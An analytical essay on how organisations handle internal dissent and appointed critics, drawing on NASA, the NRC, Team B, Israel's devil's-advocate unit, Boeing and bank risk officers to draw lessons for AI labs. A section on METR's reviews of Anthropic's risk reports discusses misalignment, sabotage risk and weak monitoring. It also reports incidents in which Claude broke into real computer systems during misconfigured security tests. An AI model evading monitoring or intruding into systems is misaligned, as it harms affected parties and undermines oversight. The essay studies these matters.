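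In February 2009 NASA postponed another Discovery flight because engineers objected that they needed more data on a type of fuel valve that had broken on the previous mission. They raised the objection in an ordinary launch review, not through the formal dissent procedure. The separate chain of command may have made them more willing to insist on the data, but they might have done so anyway.

NASA has an older, anonymous channel, which it set up in 1987 after the loss of the shuttle Challenger. Staff post a safety concern to a contractor, who removes anything that identifies the sender before passing it to safety officials. Staff had used the channel at least 808 times by 2020, almost 25 times a year. That is more than the yearly average for the Dissent Channel or either NRC procedure, though the organisations differ in size and the channels cover different subjects. But people who must stay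 anonymous can't easily argue with a poor answer.

### Does the dissenter get a reasoned answer from someone who can change the decision?

| Procedure | Who answers | Can they change the decision? | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Policy Planning Staff | Not by themselves | A substantive reply, sometimes only a restatement of policy | None |
| NRC non-concurrence | A senior manager | Yes, before it is final | Written, if the dissenter asks | Only over whether the objection qualifies |
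| NRC Differing Professional Opinion | An office director or regional administrator | Yes, but it is already in force | Written | To the executive director |
| NASA formal dissent | The lowest manager with authority | Yes, usually before it takes effect | Written | Up to the administrator |

On paper, NASA's procedure does best and the State Department's does worst, partly because the agencies handle different kinds of disputes. A panel can check a calculation about a reactor, but it can't settle whether the United States should bomb Syria. A dispute about releasing an AI model falls somewhere between the two.

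A problem with this standard is that the people who can change a decision often made it themselves, or work closely with those who did, and may write a careful explanation defending it. An appeal to someone more distant helps. The US Department of Energy, which based its own channel partly on the NRC's, also has a rule that helps. A manager there needs a senior official's approval to depart from the review panel's recommendation. This makes it harder to ignore a panel that agrees with the dissenter, though the manager can still follow one that disagrees without needing approval.

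### Do channels absorb dissent without acting on it?

The *New York Times* suggested in November 1971 that the State Department had designed its dissent channel to curb leaks, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. William Macomber, the official who led the department's reforms, said of dissent that "we want to keep it in the house". The *Foreign Service Journal* (2011) argues that the Nixon administration misled the public by presenting the channel as a way to give ordinary diplomats more influence.

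Thomas Boyatt's experience shows the drawbacks of the State Department's Dissent Channel. In August 1974 he used it to criticise American policy on Cyprus, where a coup and a Turkish invasion had just killed thousands of people. He waited four months for a reply. When a congressional committee demanded his memo, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the committee a document that mixed pieces of the memo with other material to hide which parts were Boyatt's. Boyatt chose not to go to Congress or the press because he feared this would turn managers against later dissenters. Decades later, he wrote of being "haunted" by the choice.

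The NRC managers and staff whom Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the agency would keep both of its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal way to express their views and get a response. That is a decent way to treat employees, but a procedure that never changes a decision does little for safety, and it could do harm if it leads people to believe that somebody has dealt with the problem.

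The number of formal cases that succeed probably understates a channel's influence. A manager who knows an engineer can demand a panel has a reason to settle the argument first. Donald Steinberg, who helped create a channel at USAID in 2011, remembers people using it only once in the next two years. Over the same period, more staff brought their concerns directly to his office, especially about human rights in Myanmar and Syria. The channel's announcement may have encouraged them, although events in both countries also gave them more to report. Harrison notes that nobody can measure how many disagreements NRC staff settle before they become formal.

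A channel is most likely to take in dissent without changing decisions when people must give up their other options to use it and the reply comes too late or from someone without power. The State Department's channel has often had all of these faults. The main fault of the NRC's channel was that replies came too late, but staff could ask the agency to publish the objection and the answer so that outsiders could judge the reasons.

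## Do red teams and appointed critics work?

A dissent channel only works if someone is willing to use it. An organisation can also make criticism a permanent job, by setting up a red team or asking outsiders to review its judgements, so that it gets objections even when no employee volunteers one.

Leaders learn little from the mere fact that a permanent critic objects, because the critic would probably have objected even if the majority were right. A colleague without that role objects because of something they believe about the decision. Suppose the majority view is wrong 5% of the time, and the critic attacks it every time it is wrong and 90% of the time when it is right. An attack then raises the chance that the view is wrong from 5% to only 5.5%. If a colleague objects to 60% of wrong views and 10% of right ones, their objection raises the chance to 24%. To benefit from a permanent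 critic, leaders have to study the critic's reasons.

Permanent critics have more time than a worried colleague and can often see secret material. But the organisation they criticise gives them that time and access, and it may also choose them, pay them and end their role. An internal red team depends on the organisation for promotions too. Outside critics risk less in their careers, but staff can more easily withhold information from them.

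### Team B and the Soviet Union

In the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to the US president believed that the intelligence agencies' joint reports, called National Intelligence Estimates, were underestimating Soviet long-range nuclear forces. In August 1975 the board's chairman, George Anderson, proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data and see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off. It asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed, although his top analysts argued against it.

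The board's members helped choose the critics. According to Fandom's *Team B*, 16 outside experts formed three panels to study Soviet air defences against low-flying aircraft, missile accuracy, and strategic policy and objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as Team B. Its members largely shared the board's suspicions. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* reprints one detractor's complaint that they had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm".

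Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It argued that American analysts had missed this because they judged Soviet forces by mutual assured destruction, the American idea that neither side can win because each could destroy the other.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later investigated the exercise. In its 1978 report (*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*), it approved of using outside critics but found that the choice of members had decided the Pipes panel's result in advance. The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing the agreed alternatives to the new one. The agencies weakened their own side by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents. Then someone leaked one-sided accounts to the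 press.

Three senators added their own views, including Gary Hart and Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Hart thought the exercise was a political effort to force a bleaker estimate, and that it had intimidated analysts with more balanced opinions. Moynihan replied that a panel meant to find out why past estimates had been too mild would naturally consist of people who thought they had been. He added that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

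Moynihan had a point, because a red team doesn't have to be balanced if its readers know it is arguing for one side. But nobody appointed a second panel to argue that the estimates were too alarming. The agencies didn't fill that role, because their analysts held a wide range of views and their estimates were a compromise. The president's advisers therefore heard a determined advocate for only one side.

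The committee's senators chose not to judge whose estimates were right. Malcolm Wallop objected that the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy, which later evidence has made easier to judge. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. The panel also found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway, so hardly any evidence could have reassured it.

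In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown more slowly since 1976 than it had thought. In 1989 it found that its official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had repeatedly exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. Team B had wanted to make the official view more alarming when it was already too alarming.

Team B was right about some things. As Wallop pointed out, earlier estimates had said the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, but they did. The CIA's internal comment on Team B's work, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but accepts that analysts had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. *From the Archives* (2025), published by NIPP, a think tank sympathetic to Team B, argues that American analysts still make some of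 the mistakes Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation.

Team B found real faults in the agencies' methods but produced a worse estimate. The board had chosen critics to correct an old error, and those critics kept arguing for the same correction after the agencies had begun to err in the opposite direction. A lab could make the same mistake by filling its red team with people who correctly warned about its last model.

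The two technical panels had a better reception. The Senate committee found that they and the agencies' analysts had listened to each other, and that the panels had contributed constructively. Two sides can argue more productively about a missile's accuracy, where they can look at the same measurements, than about a government's secret intentions.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose intelligence officers had been convinced that Egypt was not ready for war. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended a devil's-advocate unit, and military intelligence created one. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

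The unit takes an assessment that most analysts accept, looks for evidence against it, and builds the best case for another explanation. Its head can send the result directly to senior commanders and politicians. Unlike an ordinary dissenter, the unit has a duty to object and can bypass the people it disagrees with.

By 2023 most Israeli officials believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, did not want a major war. The IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief, but its head still challenged this belief. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 that the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before the 7 October attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of these warnings were written and went to all the senior decision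 makers in the army and the government. The Cipher Brief also mentions two written assessments that September.

These reports refute early claims that Israeli intelligence had no warning. *The October 7 Attack* (Wyss, 2024) lists those claims among several supposed facts that turned out to be dubious or false. But people who talk to journalists after a disaster often want to shift the blame, so the details of who warned whom deserve some caution.

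Other people had given more specific warnings. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, wrote in an email that Hamas's plan was no longer "only on paper", according to IDA, an American defence research institute. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." According to Lawfare, soldiers watching the border had spent a year reporting suspicious activity near the fence, including attempts to knock out security cameras.

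The sergeant and the soldiers at the fence knew details but had little influence. The head of the unit could reach the country's leaders but, as far as published accounts show, warned of a confrontation only in general terms. The two kinds of warning would have been much harder to dismiss together than separately. Sincere dissent often works better than assigned dissent in laboratory experiments, but that can't explain what happened in Israel, because officers also dismissed the sergeant, whose dissent was sincere.

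The evidence on the night of the attack didn't change many minds either. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, the Israeli military's inquiry identified five warning signs in the hours before the invasion, and officers explained them all away. Officers who already believed that Hamas wanted calm could find a harmless explanation for each sign.

The unit's job was to challenge the accepted view, and it had done so for about fifty years. Nobody has published a list of its other warnings, so we can't tell how often it was wrong or how seriously the leaders should have taken this one.

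### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Frontier labs also use outside critics. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about the models' dangers. In October 2026 it published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

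Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably can't do much harm in secret, that its tests would probably have revealed severe and widespread misalignment, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Each of these arguments is supposed to help if another fails.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they could not check the claims against Anthropic's own records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

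METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to the safeguards or to training meant to make models behave well. Limited ability becomes a weaker reason to accept Anthropic's conclusion with each more capable model. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

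The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep them secret, since they could help someone avoid the monitoring. But a reader of the public report would have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards. Readers learned this only because outsiders had seen both versions.

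### Access and independence

METR reviewed other parts of Anthropic's reports in 2026, including two sections on the risk that AI could take over research and development. Its access to information varied a lot.

| METR's review | What METR could see | Did it agree on the level of risk? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | The report and some private material | Yes, but because of other evidence | A staff survey proved little |
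| October, on misalignment | The internal report only | Yes, as a best guess | Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk |
| November, on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Yes | The models may have crossed a warning threshold |

More access made METR's criticism more specific. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models carried little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

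Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of Anthropic's report was also less certain than the public one. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its private estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

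Giving reviewers more access also meant Anthropic had more to withhold from the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could share their main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, and METR published a list of what it could and could not discuss, but outsiders still have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

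Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many METR staff under the rules for financial auditors.

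Gyges is clearly right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. The effect of the social ties is harder to judge. METR has severely criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which a captured reviewer would probably avoid, but in all three reviews it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. Perhaps the risk was low each time, or perhaps people find it easier to tell acquaintances that their argument is weak than that their product is dangerous. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from the verdicts alone, just as leaders learn little from the verdict of someone who always objects.

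A reviewer chosen by someone other than management would help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz analysed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report also includes a review of its misalignment argument by Claude, the model family the argument is about. An AI reviewer can read a long report quickly, but any fault in Claude that Anthropic's tests missed might also make its review unreliable.

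### What the critics changed

Anthropic also has an internal stress-testing team that looks for holes in the company's safety arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models carried a very low but not negligible risk. Anthropic published it with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and a review by METR, which had seen the stress-testing team's draft. The report went through several revisions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

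This is a good arrangement, because outsiders can compare the argument with the objections, and METR can find out whether colleagues raised a problem that management would rather not discuss. But it is hard to tell which changes the internal team caused, with two sets of critics commenting on the same drafts.

The effect of outside criticism is easier to follow in two reports from February 2026. METR reviewed the first version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR wrote a second review because it expected the public report to change in the same way (METR, 2026). According to the full review (METR, 2026), METR could see five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

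The other report claimed that AI automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate research in an important field.

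METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version. It took those expected changes into account in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but still thought Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic could quickly fix a miscounted answer, but better evidence would have required another survey or different tests.

Preparing for a critic can also reveal a mistake before the critic finds it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. The company had searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity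 incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

There is less evidence that critics change releases. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of a costly safety decision. He says the company has very strong safeguards against biological weapons because trials of how much its models could help people make such weapons had worrying results. If the account is right, unwelcome test results changed the product. But Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, and raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A lab therefore also needs critics who keep testing safeguards after they are in place.

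### Why some critics were heeded

Critics were most successful when they pointed out something specific that others could check. Anthropic's staff could open the missing records, and intelligence analysts could go through the technical panels' measurements of missiles. Nobody could check in this way whether Hamas wanted a war. The Israeli unit asked leaders to give up a belief about an enemy's intentions and to act before they had proof.

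How much an organization must disrupt its plans to act on a criticism also matters. Anthropic could accept METR's corrections without delaying a model. An Israeli commander who accepted the unit's warning might have had to move troops to the Gaza border and keep them there for weeks, for an attack that might never come. METR's most serious criticism, that Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk, is more like the Israeli case, because acting on it could mean slowing development until the tests improve.

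METR's ability to publish gives Anthropic another reason to respond. If the company ignores a mistake, customers and politicians can read about it, although Anthropic's veto over the October review weakened this threat. The Israeli unit's papers were secret, so leaders could ignore them without explaining themselves to anyone outside.

But critics can gain influence without being right. Moynihan observed that by 1978 Team B's view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability", helped by prominent supporters and a series of leaks.

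## What do engineering disasters and bank losses show about overruled safety staff?

The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 had a specific technical objection, which is usually the kind that works best for critics. At first they told NASA that waiting until the afternoon might be enough. They lost the argument, and seven astronauts died the next morning. Cases like this are the best-known evidence that organisations should listen to their safety staff, but inquiries collect such evidence only after something has gone wrong.

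### The night before Challenger's launch

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The joint flexed at ignition, and the first ring had to close the gap within a fraction of a second to hold back the hot gas. The second ring was meant as a backup, but NASA had officially considered it unreliable since 1982.

On 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, learned that the night would be extremely cold, with 26°F (−3°C) forecast for the launch. At 8.45 that evening they joined a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

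According to testimony to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, the engineers relied mostly on that earlier flight. Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it jet black. They also knew that cold makes rubber stiff. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack rather than a sponge. But a flight at 75°F had also left some soot, and rings had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F. Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the danger when asked. He had been trying since October to get better data on how cold rubber springs back.

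NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, rejected the recommendation. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he said, according to Thiokol manager Allan McDonald. Mulloy later testified that people had taken the remark out of context. The boosters had flown 24 times under the existing rules, and he thought a new temperature limit, proposed the night before a launch, needed careful thought because it could ground the shuttle for months. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

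Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then decided among themselves. Their technical argument was that rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut out far more rubber than any flight had burned away. Thiokol came back on the line, called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

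### How the burden of proof moved

Lund later told the commission why he had changed his mind. Before all previous launches, Thiokol had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready. That evening, he and his colleagues ended up trying to prove that the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Nobody could have proved that the launch was dangerous, since no shuttle had ever flown in such cold. Missing data are a reason to wait if engineers must show that a launch is safe, but a reason to go if they must show that it is dangerous. An engineer who put the chance of disaster at 10% would have had an excellent reason to wait for a warmer day, but nothing close to proof. OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason for caution in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking skill.

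The engineers could have made a stronger case with existing data. They and the managers argued mostly about two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, which made temperature look unimportant. The Presidential Commission later plotted every flight, including those with no damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Nobody could have used the plot to predict what would happen at 26°F, but it would have answered the claim that the data were inconclusive about cold.

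The objection also never reached the people with the final say. Mulloy spoke that night to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships. He did not mention the O-rings, because he believed the issue had been resolved at his own level. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director was certain he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F limit. He may well be right, though it would have been hard for him to say anything else after the accident.

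### Pressure from managers, or years of habit?

One explanation is that the engineers knew the danger and their managers overruled them to protect the schedule and the business. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer". *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), an essay on McDonald's memoir, adds that NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed a large contract, which together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. NASA itself wanted to reach 24 launches a year.

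The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same theory but abandoned it about a year into her research. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that several supposed violations turned out to follow NASA's rules. For example, the commission was angry that Mulloy had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which its members took to mean that he had ignored a ban on flying. But at NASA, a constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded the result.

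Vaughan calls what happened the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage to an O-ring after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it and decided the risk was acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When that flight came back safely, it became a precedent for accepting similar or slightly worse damage. This cycle repeated for years. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves produced the analyses that justified earlier flights.

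Vaughan also found that the engineers were less united than the public hearings suggested. Fifteen working engineers took part in the call, but the commission heard only from the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Both accounts can be true if the engineers who supported the launch kept quiet, which would have made it harder for managers to tell how widespread the opposition was.

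Vaughan's account is more convincing about the years before the accident, when engineers and managers mostly agreed to keep flying, than about the half-hour in which Lund changed his mind. Thiokol's managers had no new flight data, but their customer was unhappy. Vaughan thinks everyone was still following their organisation's habits that night. Boisjoly read this in a draft and told her that she made him and the others sound like puppets.

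The two explanations call for different remedies. If leaders knowingly gamble, a lab needs a safety officer who can stop them. If the whole organisation gradually gets used to a danger, the safety officer probably will too. Suppose a model misbehaves slightly in a test, the lab releases it, and nothing bad happens. The safety team may then, in good faith, accept slightly worse behaviour from the next model. A limit set in advance, or a reviewer who wasn't involved in the earlier decisions, would help more than a veto held by someone who approved them.

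### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

Seventeen years later, NASA lost another shuttle after getting used to another kind of damage. Pieces of foam insulation kept breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft, although the design rules prohibited any shedding. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), over 113 missions NASA came to see the strikes mainly as a maintenance problem. Managers were also under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent out a screensaver that counted down to that date.

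The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of foam around two feet long hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour (NASA 2013). Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but the film didn't show how badly it had damaged the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

The board traced three separate requests for pictures. Two led to informal calls to the Defense Department. The third came from Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team analysing the strike. He e-mailed a manager in his own engineering department, who did not pass the request on to the people running the mission. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* also describes an earlier, unanswered e-mail in which Rocha asked whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing.

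Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, heard on 22 January that someone was looking for pictures and tried to find out who. According to CBS News, nobody at a meeting that day said they had asked for them, and Ham told an official she couldn't find the source of the request. She did not ask Rocha's team, and the effort to get pictures ended. Rocha drafted an angry e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. He later said he regretted not speaking up. Ham said none of the engineers had come to her. Columbia broke apart during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

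At Thiokol, managers heard the objection and overruled it. At NASA in 2003, a request for pictures of the wing passed through people who each had a small reason not to push it, and the person who cancelled it didn't know who had made it. The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers. The board found that they had to show the wing was in danger before they could get the pictures, but they needed the pictures to show it. A safety team at a lab would be in the same position if it had to demonstrate a risk before it could get the computing power to test for it.

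Pictures would have cost very little compared with delaying a launch. Furniss reports that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, testified that NASA's bureaucracy had even kept it from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. Ham's belief that NASA could do little about foam damage during a flight gave her a reason to think the images unimportant. The board later judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but possible if NASA had understood the damage early enough. After the accident, NASA gave its engineers their separate chain of command.

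### Boeing's survey and the proposals it rejected

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know the system existed.

Some of the best evidence on dissent at Boeing dates from before the crashes, so hindsight can't have influenced it. In November 2016 the company surveyed employees who checked its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. These employees had to protect the public but depended on Boeing for their pay. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, 39% of those who replied said they had experienced what they saw as potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences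 of reporting it. But there are no comparable figures from manufacturers whose planes did not crash, so it is hard to say how unusual the pressure was.

The committee also collected warnings and proposals that Boeing had turned down. In 2015 an employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS malfunction, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Curtis Ewbank, an engineer, had worked on synthetic airspeed, which checks the plane's speed against several other instruments and can reveal a bad sensor. He complained in 2019 that managers had rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and the extra pilot training it might require. Boeing already used such a system on the 787. Ewbank thought it might have prevented the crashes, but nobody can test that.

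Other warnings in the report have less to do with the crashes. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory, urged Boeing to pause production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. But Indonesian investigators traced the bad sensor in the first crash to a repair shop in Florida, not to the factory. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) highlights the finding that FAA managers overruled their own experts "at the behest of Boeing". One of those disputes was about protecting the rudder cables from engine debris, which played no part in either crash.

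All these people may have been right. A factory can be dangerously overworked without causing a particular accident. But readers of a report on two crashes will tend to assume that every warning in it predicted them. The House Transportation Committee also noted that its Democratic majority staff had prepared the report, though the report's main technical criticisms of MCAS match those of other investigations.

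### The warnings that inquiries don't see

Suppose an organisation considers 1,000 launches, 10 of which would end in disaster. Its engineers object to some of the launches, and managers accept half of the objections. In one version, the engineers can tell dangerous launches from safe ones fairly well, and in the other they object to 80% of launches at random.

| | Skilled engineers | Random objections |
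|---|---|---|
| Objections to dangerous launches | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Objections to safe launches | 100 of 990 | 792 of 990 |
| Disasters after an ignored objection | 4 | 4 |
| Disasters with no objection | 2 | 2 |
| Disasters prevented | 4 | 4 |
| Safe launches stopped | 50 | 396 |

In both organisations, an inquiry into the six disasters would find that managers had ignored a warning in four of them. The investigators would probably recommend listening to engineers more. That would be good advice in the first organisation, but in the second, launches that engineers object to are no more likely to fail than others, so managers would do just as well by cancelling launches at random. To tell the two organisations apart, the investigators would need to count the objections to launches that went well, which accident investigators rarely have a reason to do.

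Inquiries also miss the warnings that managers accepted. Vaughan points out that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier delayed another launch by two months. NASA had delayed Challenger three times, and the shuttle flight before it seven times. If one of those delays prevented a disaster, there was no inquiry into it. NASA often listened to its engineers, so the one decision made on the 27 January call does not prove that it generally ignored them.

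Investigators can partly get around this by judging the reasons for a warning instead of counting warnings. Boisjoly's argument about stiff rubber would have been good even if the next day's launch had succeeded, and the plot of all 24 flights supports it. Temperature had seemed unimportant when only the flights with damage were plotted. Studying only disasters can mislead in a similar way, by making every objection seem wise.

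### Banks with powerful risk officers

Studies of banks can include the organisations where nothing went wrong. Most large banks have a chief risk officer, whose job is to keep traders and lenders from taking dangerous risks. Like a lab's head of safety, this person has to restrain colleagues who bring in the money.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009 on the strength and independence of its risk management. The score combined six facts:

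- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether the committee met more often than those of other banks

Pay is a crude measure of power but hard to fake. The chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the observations.

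Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk, the danger of large losses, as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This fall was typically 4.7%. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks), its tail risk the following year was 5% to 13% lower, depending on the method. That would be a useful but modest reduction in the average fall, from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

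Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores were more profitable across the whole period, and that outside the crisis their shareholders did neither better nor worse. If strict risk officers had reduced losses simply by blocking a lot of good business, these banks should have earned less in ordinary years, and the study found no sign of this. The officers may therefore have helped their banks tell good risks from bad ones, instead of just making them stricter.

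### Did the risk officers cause the difference?

A cautious bank might avoid dangerous loans and also hire a powerful risk officer, even if the officer makes no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this idea. The banks with the highest tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change.

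To account for lasting attitudes, they compared each bank with itself in different years, and tail risk was still lower after the score had risen. But a bank that had just had a scare might cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. To address this, they predicted each bank's later score from how much other banks of similar size had changed their risk management between 1998 and 2000, when many banks strengthened it. A scare at one bank shouldn't affect that prediction, and a higher predicted score still went with lower tail risk.

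The method works only if the changes at similar-sized banks affected a bank's risk only through its risk management. That is plausible but not certain, since banks of similar size often have similar customers and businesses. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in a bank's appetite for risk can't explain the whole result, which seems fair.

The officer's power may also matter less than the headline result suggests. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were associated mainly with better oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither factor alone was clearly linked to tail risk. A lab that gives its head of safety a senior title and a large salary may therefore gain little unless its board also has directors who understand the subject and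 meet often.

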